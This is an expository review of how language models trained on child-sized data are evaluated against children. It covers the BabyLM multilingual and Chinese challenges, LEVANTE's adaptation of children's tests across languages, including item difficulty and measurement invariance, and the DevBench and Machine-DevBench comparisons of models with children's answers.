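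Much of that gain probably reflects a problem with one model. BabyBERTa, a compact design, scored only 28.3% on this task after training on French speech to children, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa, another design, reached 64.1% with the same French text. Adding English to the Wikipedia training data raised RoBERTa's score only from 65.5% to 66.1%. It seems more likely that the French-only BabyBERTa models failed to learn the task than that models need English data to learn it in French.

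Binyamin and Sulem write that English models consistently did better than French ones. This is mostly true of the question-answering tasks, but they had translated or adapted the French versions of those tests from English by machine. On the grammar tests, which linguists had prepared in both languages, their French-only BabyBERTa models scored slightly higher than the English-only ones.

### Whether speech to children helps with grammar

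Francesca Padovani and colleagues tested whether training language models on speech to children improves their grammar in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025). As Jumelet and colleagues summarise the result, it did not do so consistently in English, French or German, even though such simple, repetitive speech seems likely to help a learner with grammar.

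The scores that Binyamin and Sulem report on CLAMS show how inconsistent the effect can be. These are for BabyBERTa, trained on about 2.5 million words in total:

| Training text | English grammar | French grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children, tested language only | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| Wikipedia, tested language only | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Speech to children, both languages | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| Wikipedia, both languages | 63.1% | 60.1% |

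Speech to children gave better results than Wikipedia when the models learned one language, but worse results when they learned two. Binyamin and Sulem suggest that Wikipedia's uniform style makes it easier to generalise across languages. The evidence for this is weak. When they trained bilingual models on a larger set of Wikipedia text, about 10 million words, scores dropped to around 50%, no better than guessing. If the style of the text really helped, adding more of it should not remove the advantage. RoBERTa also showed almost no bilingual advantage with Wikipedia in English.

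The benefit of training on speech to children is better supported in single-language models, at least for French. RoBERTa scored 61.8% when trained on French speech to children and 53.2% when trained on French Wikipedia. In English, its scores were 54.4% and 52.7%, a much smaller difference.

The results may be mixed because different parts of a language benefit from different input. Jumelet and colleagues cite a study of German models in which complex sentences helped with syntax, while sentence fragments helped with learning words. Speech to children contains many fragments, so a model trained on it might do well at vocabulary and badly at grammar, and an average score would hide this.

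The experiments show only that, in three well-studied European languages, the words spoken to children are not reliably better than other text for teaching a model grammar. They don't show that this speech is unimportant for children, who may also learn from the surroundings and social interaction that a transcript mostly leaves out.

### The 2026 multilingual challenge

The BabyLM Challenge added a multilingual track in 2026, with English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams can choose their own mix of text, up to 100 million words after adjusting for the byte premium. Each model can be trained on no more than a billion words, counting repeats. Teams must also submit copies of the model saved at intervals during training, so others can see what it learned first.

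Choshen and colleagues limited the track to English, Dutch and Chinese because using all of BabyBabelLM would require more training text than the challenge allows, and because these three languages have a broad range of tests. They included English so that teams could compare results with the older English tracks. Dutch is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet, while Chinese differs from both in grammar and script.

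This choice makes the track manageable but limits what it can show. If a model transfers more from English to Dutch than to Chinese, the cause could be similar grammar, shared words or the shared alphabet. Turkish would help separate these causes because it uses the Latin alphabet but has a very different grammar. But Turkish has far fewer resources, and the track favours languages that already have good tests, much as the published research on children does.

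The organisers do not appear to have published an overall report on the track since their workshop in late October 2026, but individual papers give some results. *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) lists the best grammar scores on the public leaderboard in early May: 80.8% in English, 81.7% in Dutch and 78.6% in Chinese. Each language had its own test, and the English model was trained on about twice as many words as the other two, so the scores are not directly comparable.

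In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) used the track's official tests to compare different mixes of the three languages. An equal mix averaged 46.23 across all tasks and languages. The best mix, with 60% Dutch and 20% each of English and Chinese, averaged 46.67. They trained each model only once, so such a small difference could easily be due to chance, and they warn against concluding that an unequal mix is better.

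Their other result is more convincing. In all 15 comparisons, models trained on all three languages from the start scored higher than models trained on one language first and the others later. Both groups were trained on the same text for the same number of passes. With 80% English, for example, the average Dutch score was 46.6 for the mixed order and 40.8 for the staged one. Staged training lowered scores most in the languages introduced later.

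Hwang and colleagues say that their setup does not directly represent bilingual people, which limits what this result can show about whether children should start a second language early. They also trained their models on Wikipedia, to keep the type of text the same in all three languages, so the training data resembles a child's only in amount.

### The Chinese challenge

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a competition for Chinese alone, in which 18 teams trained models on up to 102 million Chinese words. The organisers held a separate event because Chinese writing has no spaces between words and its characters carry information about both sound and structure. Tests designed for alphabetic languages do not measure how models handle these features.

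The 14 tasks fell into three groups. The first covered grammar and comprehension. The second compared the models' internal activity with brain scans of 11 people reading single words and 12 people listening to stories. The third tested knowledge of characters. In one task, a model had to choose the true statement that the characters for "machine" and "chicken" sound the same (both are *jī*) over a false statement about another pair.

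Knowledge of characters largely decided the overall ranking, because scores varied most there. The winning team, BabyDragon, scored 91.6 on characters, while the organisers' small baseline models scored between 50.7 and 52.5. On grammar and comprehension, BabyDragon scored 60.0, compared with 61.0 for the best entry and 57.7 for the best small baseline. Scores on the brain-scan tasks were even closer together.

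BabyDragon trained its model to predict pronunciations and added 6.8 million words of generated examples and facts, many of them about how characters sound or are built. The model could then recognise pairs of characters with the same sound that were not among those facts, so it had not just memorised them. But it had to work out the sounds from writing, whereas Chinese children know that "machine" and "chicken" sound alike long before they can read either character.

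### Missing answers from children

The tests in BabyBabelLM and the multilingual track measure how often a model's choices match adult grammar or the answer an adult test-writer considers right. They were not designed to compare models with children, and, as with Zorro, even a high score doesn't show how a model compares with a three-year-old.

Some tests go beyond what most adults would call grammar. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a model on 92 million words of French, and it scored 86.0% on a test from Quebec. Part of that test follows the province's official language guidance and treats *matcher*, borrowed from English "match", as wrong and *correspondre* as right. A child in Montreal who had learned *matcher* from the people around her at home would lose a point for using it.

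The English tracks have started to include human data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes new tasks that assess how human-like a model is. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 version compares the order in which a model learns words with data on children's vocabularies. It measures how well the model predicts each word at successive points in training. The other measure of human-likeness uses reading times and eye movements.

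Hwang and colleagues' list of multilingual tasks has no equivalent for Dutch or Chinese. Vocabulary questionnaires exist for Mandarin, so organisers could add a similar comparison, limited to vocabulary, without testing any more children.

The gap between the models and the research on children is especially clear for Sesotho. BabyBabelLM has a Sesotho model whose training text includes about 421,000 words of transcribed speech. Jumelet and colleagues tested the model on topics, inference, exam knowledge and reading comprehension, but not on grammar. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the model learns the passive early, like the children Demuth and colleagues studied.

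## Adapting a test to another language

Translating an English test and giving it to children would be the quickest way to get a Turkish or Sesotho test with children's answers. The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a network of research teams that give the same tasks to children in several countries, has done this in Spanish and German. The Jacobs Foundation started the project, and a centre at Stanford University develops the tasks (Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*). The first sites were in Ontario, Bogotá and Leipzig, and the current tasks suit children aged 5 to 12.

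### "Fan", "suede" and "they"

Allums, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe some of the translation problems in *Speaking Every Child's Language*. In one vocabulary task, children hear a word and choose the matching picture. English "fan" can mean a person who admires a team or a machine that cools a room, but Spanish has *admirador* for the person and *ventilador* for the machine. A child who hears *admirador* and sees a ceiling fan has no correct picture to choose. A translator who can see the pictures should catch this kind of ordinary mistranslation.

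"Suede" is a harder case because the translation was correct. The word is difficult for English- and Spanish-speaking children, but German-speaking children found it easy. German for "suede" is *Wildleder*, literally "wild leather", so a child who knows *Leder* ("leather") can work out the answer without having heard *Wildleder* before. German builds many long words out of short ones, and Allums and colleagues say it can be difficult to find words that don't give German speakers this advantage.

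In the grammar task, children match a sentence such as "they are jumping over the wall" to one of four pictures. English "they" doesn't show whether the group is boys or girls, but Spanish *ellos* and *ellas* do. If only one of the four pictures showed girls, a Spanish-speaking child who heard *ellas* could choose it without understanding the rest of the sentence. LEVANTE avoids this by controlling whether the groups in each item's pictures are boys or girls.

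### Item difficulty

"Suede" and *Wildleder* have the same meaning and can share a picture, but one is much harder than the other. Test designers express this as item difficulty, a number that shows how hard a question is for a given population. LEVANTE estimates it mostly with the Rasch model, which predicts a child's chance of answering correctly from the child's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, δ (delta):

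P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a child has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals the child's ability. For a child of ability 0, the formula gives a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance on an item of difficulty −1.

Children can also guess correctly. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which compares vision-language models with LEVANTE's children, describes scoring models that account for guessing by setting a minimum chance of a correct answer for each item. When a child chooses among four pictures, the minimum is 25%, and the Rasch formula applies to the remaining 75%. The same child would then have a 45% chance on the harder item and an 80% chance on the easier one.

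Suppose researchers score German children with the English difficulties, and that "suede" has a difficulty of 1 and *Wildleder* a difficulty of −1 (both numbers are invented). Ignoring guessing, a German child of ability 0 gets *Wildleder* right 73% of the time. Only a child of ability 2 would do that well on an item of difficulty 1, so if the whole test consisted of words like this, the German child's estimated ability would be 2 instead of 0.

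Errors this large can happen in practice. LEVANTE uses adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on how the child has done so far. Xiao (2026) reports in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong* that the mathematics task started with only 23 different difficulty values for its 342 items, and that some of those values were placeholders. LEVANTE later estimated the difficulties properly and rescored 2,657 children on four tasks. Scores on mental rotation, a task in which children turn shapes in their minds, changed by nearly two points on average.

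The old values had affected the countries differently. Mathematics scores shifted most in Colombia, while in matrix reasoning, a pattern-completion task, children's rankings changed most in Germany. The new scores appear better. In matrix reasoning, the correlation between scores and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50, and 67% of the German children who took a test twice had more stable scores. But rescoring can't change which questions a child saw, so a child who was given badly chosen questions still has a less precise score.

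### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group. For a single item, *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries in school assessments, gives a precise condition: among students of equal proficiency, the chance of a correct answer must not depend on the country they come from. The paper uses γ (gamma) for an item's departure from this rule in a given country. Added to the Rasch model, it gives:

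P = exp(θ − δ + γ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ + γ))

In the invented example, "suede" has δ = 1 everywhere, with γ = 0 in English and γ = 2 in German. The condition compares children of equal ability, so a difference in average scores doesn't by itself violate it, because German-speaking children might really know more words.

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) explains the first two for a test of computational thinking given to boys and girls in grades 3 to 6. Researchers first check that the same grouping of questions fits both boys and girls. They then require each question to reflect the underlying ability equally strongly in both and check whether the model still fits. A third step, common in comparisons between countries, also requires each question to be equally difficult across groups.

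| Level | What has to be equal in all groups | What it helps researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The overall structure of the abilities |
| Metric | Also how strongly each question reflects the ability | How the ability relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also how hard each question is | Average scores |

Researchers also check individual items for differential item functioning, which occurs when children of equal ability in different groups have different chances of getting an item right. They estimate the item's difficulty separately in each group and test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The estimates for "suede" should differ in this way.

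The check can't detect a shift that affects every item equally. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so if all the German items were one point easier, the answers would look the same as if all the German children were one point more able. In *Language effects in international testing*, El Masri, Baird and Graesser make the related argument that current methods cannot show when a whole test is biased in the same direction. Researchers can find *Wildleder* because it is unusually easy compared with the other German items. If half the items were compounds of this kind, it would be much harder to find.

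El Masri and colleagues studied English, French and Arabic versions of science questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They cite earlier analyses in which items behaved more differently between distant languages, such as French and Arabic, than between closer ones, such as French and Spanish. The differences also grew with the gap in national income, so language may not be the only cause. El Masri and colleagues conclude that translation effects are unavoidable and that comparing language versions of the same science test is "strictly methodologically indefensible".

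This conclusion is too strong for some children's tasks. One of their PISA examples has a 259-word introduction, so a student needs to read well just to attempt the science. A matrix puzzle needs only brief instructions. According to LEVANTE's *Measure selection*, the project preferred tasks that depend little on language where it could. The argument applies much more directly to vocabulary and grammar tests, where a translator has to replace what the test measures.

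### How LEVANTE adapts a task

LEVANTE has more than 16,000 words to translate, including surveys and on-screen text. Each translation goes through four steps:

1. The translation programs DeepL and Google Translate produce a first draft.
2. A professional translator corrects it, using software that shows the text and pictures as a child will see them.
3. Researchers at the local site check that the wording suits children there.
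4. A speech program generates the audio, and people review it.

Local reviewers can also catch content that children wouldn't recognize. Many children in Colombia and Germany have never seen an American football, so LEVANTE uses soccer in its scenarios instead.

LEVANTE at first relied partly on back-translation, in which someone translates the new version back into English to compare it with the original. LEVANTE's *How we validate translations* reports that this often failed with idioms, cultural references and age-specific wording. The team now also measures how close the two versions' meanings are and asks an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the translation's accuracy, tone and suitability for the age group. These checks help decide which items people should review first, but they aren't designed to catch a word like *Wildleder*, which translates back into English as "suede" and has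 the right meaning and tone. LEVANTE hopes to compare future versions of its automatic checks with people's ratings of how difficult and clear each item is.

Adapting a grammar test takes more than translation. Specialists draw up a construct map for each language, which lists what a competent speaker has to know. The English list includes subject-verb agreement and sentences with several objects, while a Spanish list needs more verb endings. The team then works with an expert on how children acquire the language to remove items that don't fit and write new ones, some of which need new pictures.

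Under LEVANTE's guide for new sites, translators of existing items keep the English grammatical structure, even if the result is somewhat awkward, or keep the meaning if the language has no equivalent structure. This makes sense for a grammar task, since a simpler sentence might avoid the construction the item was written to test. But the rule doesn't always determine which sentence to use. The studies of Tagalog showed that "The horse chases the dog" has several grammatical counterparts in that language, and that children find some harder than others.

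The last stage is to try the new version on children. The guide recommends comparing each item with existing versions and checking that scores are reliable and that the language tasks still relate to one another as expected. It suggests a sample of about 200 children for finding faulty items and estimating difficulties. A team can skip this trial and correct the test after its first round of data collection. This costs less, but the first children take a less accurate test.

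### The core-tasks study

In *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks*, Kachergis, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) tested nine LEVANTE tasks on 1,034 children in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The tasks cover mathematics, reasoning, language, social understanding and executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a habitual response. In each task, children choose between a few answers on a tablet or computer. The adaptive versions of all nine tasks take about an hour in total.

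LEVANTE's summary of the study reports early evidence that the tasks are valid, meaning they measure what they should. Scores improved with age and were related to other measures in sensible directions. The improvement with age is fairly weak evidence, because children get better at almost any task as they get older. Scores on a task could improve with age in all three countries even if the task were unfairly hard in one of them.

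The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between children that doesn't come from measurement error. *Applying the Levante IRT Model to Spark Datasets* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives later figures for Hearts and Flowers, an executive function task in which children press a key on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower.

| Site | Reliability with the Rasch model | Reliability with a more flexible model |
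|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Canada | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The more flexible model lets some items separate strong and weak children more sharply than others. LEVANTE scores the task with the Rasch model, so the lower reliability figures apply. They are good enough for comparing the averages of large groups but poor for judging a single child. Reliability also varies between sites, so a relationship between this task and another measure could look weaker in Germany than in Colombia only because the German scores contain more error.

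To test invariance, LEVANTE fits multi-group models, which estimate item difficulties for several countries together. These models can hold the difficulties equal across countries or let some differ, and researchers choose the version that best fits the data. For Hearts and Flowers, LEVANTE uses a model with equal difficulties at all three sites, which corresponds to scalar invariance. One would hope for this result in a task with no words beyond the instructions.

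The grammar task apparently has a model of the same kind. The example in the setup instructions for langcog's *LEVANTE VLM Benchmark*, the public code for the comparison with AI models, is a scalar Rasch model fitted to the task's overlapping items. If "overlapping" means the items that the sites have in common, the result would be encouraging for translated grammar items, but it would not be evidence about items written for only one language.

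Tan, Cardinal and colleagues report that LEVANTE also uses multi-group models for mathematics, matrix reasoning, mental rotation and theory of mind (understanding what other people believe and feel). Using these models doesn't establish that every item is equally hard in all three countries, because even the best available model may fit some items badly. LEVANTE's *Pilot psychometric goals* sets no strict cutoff for invariance and says only that the degree of invariance limits what researchers can conclude.

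Full scalar invariance would be surprising. Frank and colleagues note that earlier studies of children's learning across countries generally don't find metric or scalar invariance, though they find configural invariance much more often. LEVANTE's three languages are all European and fairly closely related, so invariance across them would be weak evidence that it would hold for Turkish or Mandarin.

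The sites differed in more than language. Children took the tests at school in Colombia, in a laboratory in Canada and at home in Germany. Such details matter because an item can become much harder without any change of language. O'Reilly tried to apply LEVANTE's item difficulties to 803 children in a large urban school district in the United States. These children had only 750 milliseconds to respond, while LEVANTE accepts answers for up to 2,000. Reliability under the Rasch model fell to 0.38. In the round that mixes hearts and flowers, about 35% of the American children responded correctly to the first flower in the autumn, compared with roughly 75% to 85% at the LEVANTE sites. The American version also always opened that round with a flower, whereas LEVANTE's starts with a heart.

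Frank and colleagues therefore rule out saying that one country scored higher than another. They would instead compare relationships within each site, such as the link between mathematics scores and the home environment. Cardinal adds in *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation* that even these comparisons need care. For example, if most children at one site got nearly everything right, their scores would hardly vary and any relationship would look weak.

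### Why vocabulary is scored differently

Vocabulary is the only task for which LEVANTE doesn't use a multi-group model. The likely reason is that translating a vocabulary item can change its difficulty, as with "suede". The numbers in a mathematics item and the pattern in a matrix puzzle stay the same in every language, but in a vocabulary item the translator replaces the word. The new word may differ in how often children hear it, how long it is and whether its parts give away its meaning. A model with equal difficulties across languages would therefore be wrong about many items, and a model that let most difficulties differ would have few stable items left to link the languages.

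Testing whether words are equally difficult across countries takes a lot of data. In an exploratory analysis called *LEVANTE Vocab*, O'Reilly looked for words that were unusually easy or hard in one country after allowing for age. The data covered 164 words and came from 196 children in Germany, 171 in Colombia and only 20 in Canada. Even if all 20 Canadian children had answered an item and half got it right, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. O'Reilly also tried an early multi-group model but warned against interpreting its differences between countries, because it held each item's difficulty equal across them.

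The cautious solution is to estimate item difficulty separately in each language. Researchers can then compare the score of a child in Leipzig with those of other German-speaking children, but not with a score from Bogotá. This limit matters less for a benchmark like DevBench than for a ranking of countries. To find out whether a model chooses the same wrong pictures as German-speaking children, researchers need those children's answers to the German items, but they don't need a common scale with Spanish.

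LEVANTE is still working out how much its vocabulary task varies between languages, which will determine how thoroughly each new site has to adapt it. A few items have already caused enough problems that they need replacing.

### Tests designed for many languages from the start

Many international studies start with a test made for one country. *Equating Test Scores for Receptive Vocabulary Across Rounds and Cohorts* examines scores from the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, an American test that the Young Lives study of childhood poverty used in Ethiopia, India and Vietnam. The researchers used a model of item difficulty and guessing to put scores from different years and age groups on a common scale. Linking scores this way can correct for differences in item difficulty, but it can't add words missing from the original test.

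Ewa Haman and colleagues developed the Cross-linguistic Lexical Tasks mainly for bilingual preschool children, to test whether they understand and can produce nouns and verbs. Each language team chooses words from a shared set of pictures instead of translating a fixed list. The teams take into account the age at which adult speakers think they learned each word and how complex its form is. The Polish and Turkish versions can therefore contain different words but should be about equally hard.

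This addresses the main weakness of translation, though adults' ratings only estimate what children find difficult. An index of complexity could also misjudge *Wildleder*, a long word whose parts make it easy. When Haman and colleagues compared monolingual children in 17 languages, vocabulary scores were similar in 16 of them, but children speaking isiXhosa, a South African language, knew significantly fewer of the words. The scores alone can't show whether these children's vocabularies really differed or the pictures and words suited them less well.

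In the Multilingual Assessment Instrument for Narratives (MAIN), children tell a story from six pictures, such as one in which a cat tries to catch baby birds. Part of the score counts plot elements, such as a character's goal, the attempt to reach it and the outcome. Children can express these in any language and with simple or complex grammar, so this part of the score depends less on the structure of the language. MAIN is useful for comparing a bilingual child's two languages because its stories have closely matched pictures and plots. It would be less useful for testing whether a child understands the passive, because the child may tell the story without using it.

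Vocabulary questionnaires keep even less the same, since only their general layout carries over. The tools differ in what they hold constant:

| Tool | Kept across languages | Changed for each language | Shows which wrong picture a child chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEVANTE vocabulary task | Most pictures and meanings | The words, and items that don't work | Yes |
| Cross-linguistic Lexical Tasks | Set of pictures and rules for choosing words | Which words appear | Yes, in the comprehension part |
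| MAIN | Picture stories and plot scoring | Instructions and questions | No |
| Vocabulary questionnaires | General layout | The word list | No |

The comprehension part of the Cross-linguistic Lexical Tasks looks like the best model for comparing response patterns, because it combines picture choice with words selected for each language. The wrong pictures would still need checking in each language, since a wrong answer that sounds like the right one in Polish will usually sound nothing like it in Turkish.

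### Children who rarely take tests

Improving a test's wording doesn't help if the format is unfamiliar. A child in a Tseltal village, for example, may not be used to pointing at drawings for a stranger. Frank and colleagues concede that tasks like LEVANTE's will probably be inappropriate where formal schooling is uncommon, citing a 1997 paper by the psychologist Patricia Greenfield on why ability tests don't cross cultures. Walker goes further in the *2024 NCME Presidential Address*, arguing that measurement is always bound to a culture and that designers need to consider this from the beginning.

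LEVANTE responds mainly by limiting where it uses the tasks and what it concludes from them. That is a sound rule for a single study, but a multilingual benchmark that followed it would exclude many of the children researchers know least about, such as those in villages where few people go to school.

Researchers can also change the test's format, for example by having children describe pictures, as in Lesotho, or by asking caregivers questions aloud, as in Ghana. These methods reach more children, but they don't record a child's choice among four pictures, which researchers could compare directly with a model's choice.

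A third option is to keep the picture task and check whether each child can do it, as Demuth and colleagues did with simple active sentences. A child who fails on these may not understand the task, so errors on the passive would reveal little about grammar. The check is especially important because unfamiliarity with the format could make every item harder by about the same amount. A test of invariance would not detect this, and the lower scores would be mistaken for low ability. Only about half the children in Lesotho passed, so a team that wanted 200 usable sets of answers from a similar group would have to test nearly 400.

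## Direct comparisons of models with children, in English and in three languages

Researchers can give a model the same test questions that children have answered and compare the two sets of answers. DevBench makes this comparison almost entirely in English. LEVANTE-bench, released in June 2026, adds data from children who took its tasks in Spanish and German.

### The seven tasks in DevBench

Most of DevBench comes from studies that other researchers ran for their own purposes. Tan and colleagues took some of the toddler data, for example, from a study of how caregivers talk to children born early or on time. The tasks depend on English to different degrees:

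| Task | What people did | Who answered | Where English enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Heard a word and looked at two pictures | 294 toddlers (194 in the US, 100 in Australia) | The words |
| Visual vocabulary | Heard a word and chose one of four pictures | 1,780 people in the US (1,575 aged 3 to 12, and 205 adults) | The words |
| Test for Reception of Grammar | Heard a phrase or sentence and chose one of four pictures | 514 US children aged 11 to 12 | The sentences |
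| Winoground | Judged whether a caption matched a picture | 171 adults | The sentences |
| Word association | Gave the first word that came to mind | 1,040 US children aged about 5 to 10, and 6,000 adults | The words |
| Visual object categorization | Looked at pairs of pictures | 73 infants in France | Nowhere |
| THINGS | Picked the odd one out of three pictures | 12,340 adults | Only the participants |

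The last two tasks don't require a model to know English. The adults' judgements in THINGS could still reflect their language, for instance if people see two objects as more alike when they use the same word for both.

Only two DevBench tasks test grammar, and only one of those has answers from children. They averaged almost 12 years old, far older than the children in most studies of how passives or verb endings develop. DevBench can show whether a model chooses the same wrong pictures as an 11-year-old, but not whether it makes a three-year-old's grammatical mistakes. It covers vocabulary much better, with toddlers in one task and people from age three to adulthood in another.

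Some of the material is also less than ideal. The children's word associations come from a book published in 1966. Licences prevented Tan and colleagues from sharing some of the original pictures in the two looking tasks, so for those items they tested the models on similar pictures instead of the ones the children saw.

### How DevBench scores a model

For each item, a model gives every picture a number for how well it matches the word or sentence. DevBench converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1, then compares them with the shares of people who chose each picture. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

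divergence = the sum, over all pictures, of h × ln(h / m)

Here h is the share of people who chose a picture and m is the share the model gives it. The result is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows when the model gives too little weight to pictures that people choose.

Take an invented item with four pictures:

| Picture | People | Model | Model with an exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
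| Correct | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Similar to the correct one | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Less similar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without any adjustment, the four pictures contribute 0.236, −0.104, 0 and −0.035, for a divergence of about 0.10.

Some of that difference may only reflect the scale of the model's numbers, which weren't designed to match the proportions of people choosing each picture. To allow for this, DevBench raises each of the model's shares to a power, β (beta), and rescales the results to add up to 1. An exponent above 1 moves the shares further from equal, and one below 1 moves them closer. The best exponent for this item is near 1.5, which lowers the divergence to about 0.06.

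The exponent can't change how the model ranks the pictures. The model in the example still puts too much weight on the similar picture and still gives the last two pictures equal probability. DevBench fits one exponent to all the items in a task, not to a single item as in this example. A separate exponent for every item would hide more of the differences between models and people.

The worst score a model is likely to get depends on how much people agree with each other. In the example, a model that gave each of the four pictures a probability of a quarter would have a divergence of about 0.47, whatever the exponent. If people had also chosen the pictures equally often, the same model would have a perfect score of zero. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and comparisons between age groups need care.

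The two tasks that use only pictures are scored differently. Researchers calculate how similar each pair of pictures is for people and for the model, then correlate the two sets of similarities. A higher score is better on these tasks.

Tan and colleagues also estimated how closely people match each other. They randomly split the participants in half, treated one half as the model and compared it with the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the median result as the human baseline, though two complete samples would probably agree slightly better than two halves.

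### What the 2024 comparison found

The nine models in the main comparison date from 2021 to 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation. They also include an untrained model, whose settings were still random. Lower scores in this table are more human-like:

| Task | Untrained model | Best trained model | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
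| Visual vocabulary | 0.740 | 0.179 | 0.091 |
| Test for Reception of Grammar | 0.908 | 0.576 | 0.028 |
| Winoground | 0.258 | 0.250 | not available |
| Word association | 0.495 | 0.495 | not available |

On the toddler task, the best models matched the children about as closely as the children matched each other. On grammar, the best model, BLIP, was still far from the children and chose the right picture 60% of the time.

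Word association and Winoground hardly distinguished trained models from an untrained one. The task with the French infants is also a poor measure of what a model gains from training, because the untrained model's correlation with the infants was 0.246, higher than every trained model's and almost equal to the human baseline of 0.251. These infants were the only DevBench participants tested in a language other than English.

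Tan and colleagues found that more accurate models usually had more human-like response patterns. On visual vocabulary, the correlation between accuracy and similarity to people was at least 0.96 in every age group. Model size was a weaker predictor of similarity, and the number of training images was weaker still. These correlations exclude SigLIP, which Tan and colleagues treated as an outlier. SigLIP chose the right picture more often than ViLT on visual vocabulary (92% vs. 79%), but its answers diverged more from people's (0.612 vs. 0.326).

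They also found that weaker models resembled younger children more than older ones, while stronger models resembled adults. These are the visual vocabulary scores of three models, by the average age of the group:

| Model | Accuracy | Age 5.5 | Age 8.2 | Age 10.2 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-large | 97% | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.174 | 0.113 |
| ViLT | 79% | 0.248 | 0.304 | 0.293 | 0.460 |
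| CVCL | 33% | 0.468 | 0.655 | 0.667 | 1.170 |

Part of this pattern comes from how the score works. Young children's choices are more spread out than adults', so any model that guesses will look more like the children. CVCL was close to guessing, so its much better score for the youngest children than for adults doesn't mean it had learned to answer like a five-year-old. CLIP-large was also closer to the youngest children than ViLT was, despite being far more accurate. The data give stronger support to the claim that strong models answered most like adults than to the claim that weak models answered like children.

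One comparison used copies of a model, OpenCLIP, saved at different points in its training. On visual vocabulary, the early copies resembled younger children most and the later ones resembled older children and adults. But the model's judgements of which pictures were alike became less human-like over the same period.

Models and people differed most on the vocabulary items "horn", "hoe", "flan", "net" and "lollipop". "Horn" and "net" have several meanings, and someone might call a flan a pudding. People seem better than models at choosing the most likely picture when a word is ambiguous, which may explain some of the remaining differences. But which words are ambiguous depends on the language. Spanish has *cuerno* for an animal's horn and *bocina* for a car's, so this item might cause less trouble in Spanish.

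How researchers obtain a model's answers can matter as much as which model they test. Some models produce text instead of matching scores, and Tan and colleagues tested these in two ways. They either asked the model whether a caption matched the picture and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", or measured how likely it was to produce the caption. A small model called TinyLLaVA scored 0.410 on grammar with the first method, better than any model in the main comparison, and 0.738 with the second.

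### Machine-DevBench

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, May 2026) criticised DevBench and introduced an alternative called Machine-DevBench. Alvin Tan and Michael Frank worked on both papers.

One complaint is that DevBench is small. The toddler task has 75 trials using only 28 different words, and the grammar task has 77 trials, so a few odd items can noticeably change a model's score.

DevBench also doesn't control for whether the test words appear in a model's training data. In the visual vocabulary task, 21% of the words never occur in the transcripts of BabyView, the head-camera corpus. A model trained on BabyView could fail on these words because they are missing from its training text, even if it learns well from the words that are there. This is a serious problem for measuring how well a model learns. It matters less for measuring resemblance to children, who also fail on words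 they have never heard, but only if the model and the children lack the same words.

Lin and colleagues also object that DevBench covers few grammatical constructions, and that pictures made for infants may contain visual shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without understanding the word.

Machine-DevBench has about 3,700 trials in ten tasks. Two tasks cover nouns and adjectives, and the other eight cover constructions such as negation, prepositions, comparatives and relative clauses. In each trial, the model matches words to one of two pictures, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The vocabulary comes from the training text and ranges from words that occur only once to words that occur more than 512 times.

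Producing so many trials by hand would be slow, so AI models do most of it. Gemma 4 writes the captions and FLUX.2 draws the pictures, in both realistic and cartoon styles. Gemma 4 and another model, Perception Encoder, then remove unsuitable trials. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this process can favour models similar to those used to build the test. The filter for nouns and adjectives keeps only trials in which Perception Encoder gives the correct picture the higher score, so the 98.7% that a version of Perception Encoder then scored on those tasks is weak evidence of its abilities.

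The results show how hard it is to learn from a child's own recordings:

| Model | Words | Grammar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, a general-purpose model | 90.0% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Small model trained on captioned photographs | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| Same small model trained on BabyView | 53.4% | 53.8% | 53.6% |

A caption usually describes what is in its photograph, but a parent may talk about something the child isn't looking at. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers paired more and more of the captions with the wrong photographs. The small model's overall score fell steadily, from 66.5% to 48.8% when every caption was mismatched. Lin and colleagues suggest that a better learner might use cues such as pointing and gaze, or connect what someone says to something that happened a moment earlier.

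Machine-DevBench includes no answers from children. Lin and colleagues defend the benchmark partly by showing that, across 16 models they trained, its scores correlate strongly with DevBench scores, including DevBench's measure of similarity to people. But these models ranged from near chance to moderately good, so almost any reasonable test would rank them in a similar order. The correlation doesn't show that Machine-DevBench could distinguish a model that makes childlike errors from an equally accurate model whose errors are unlike children's.

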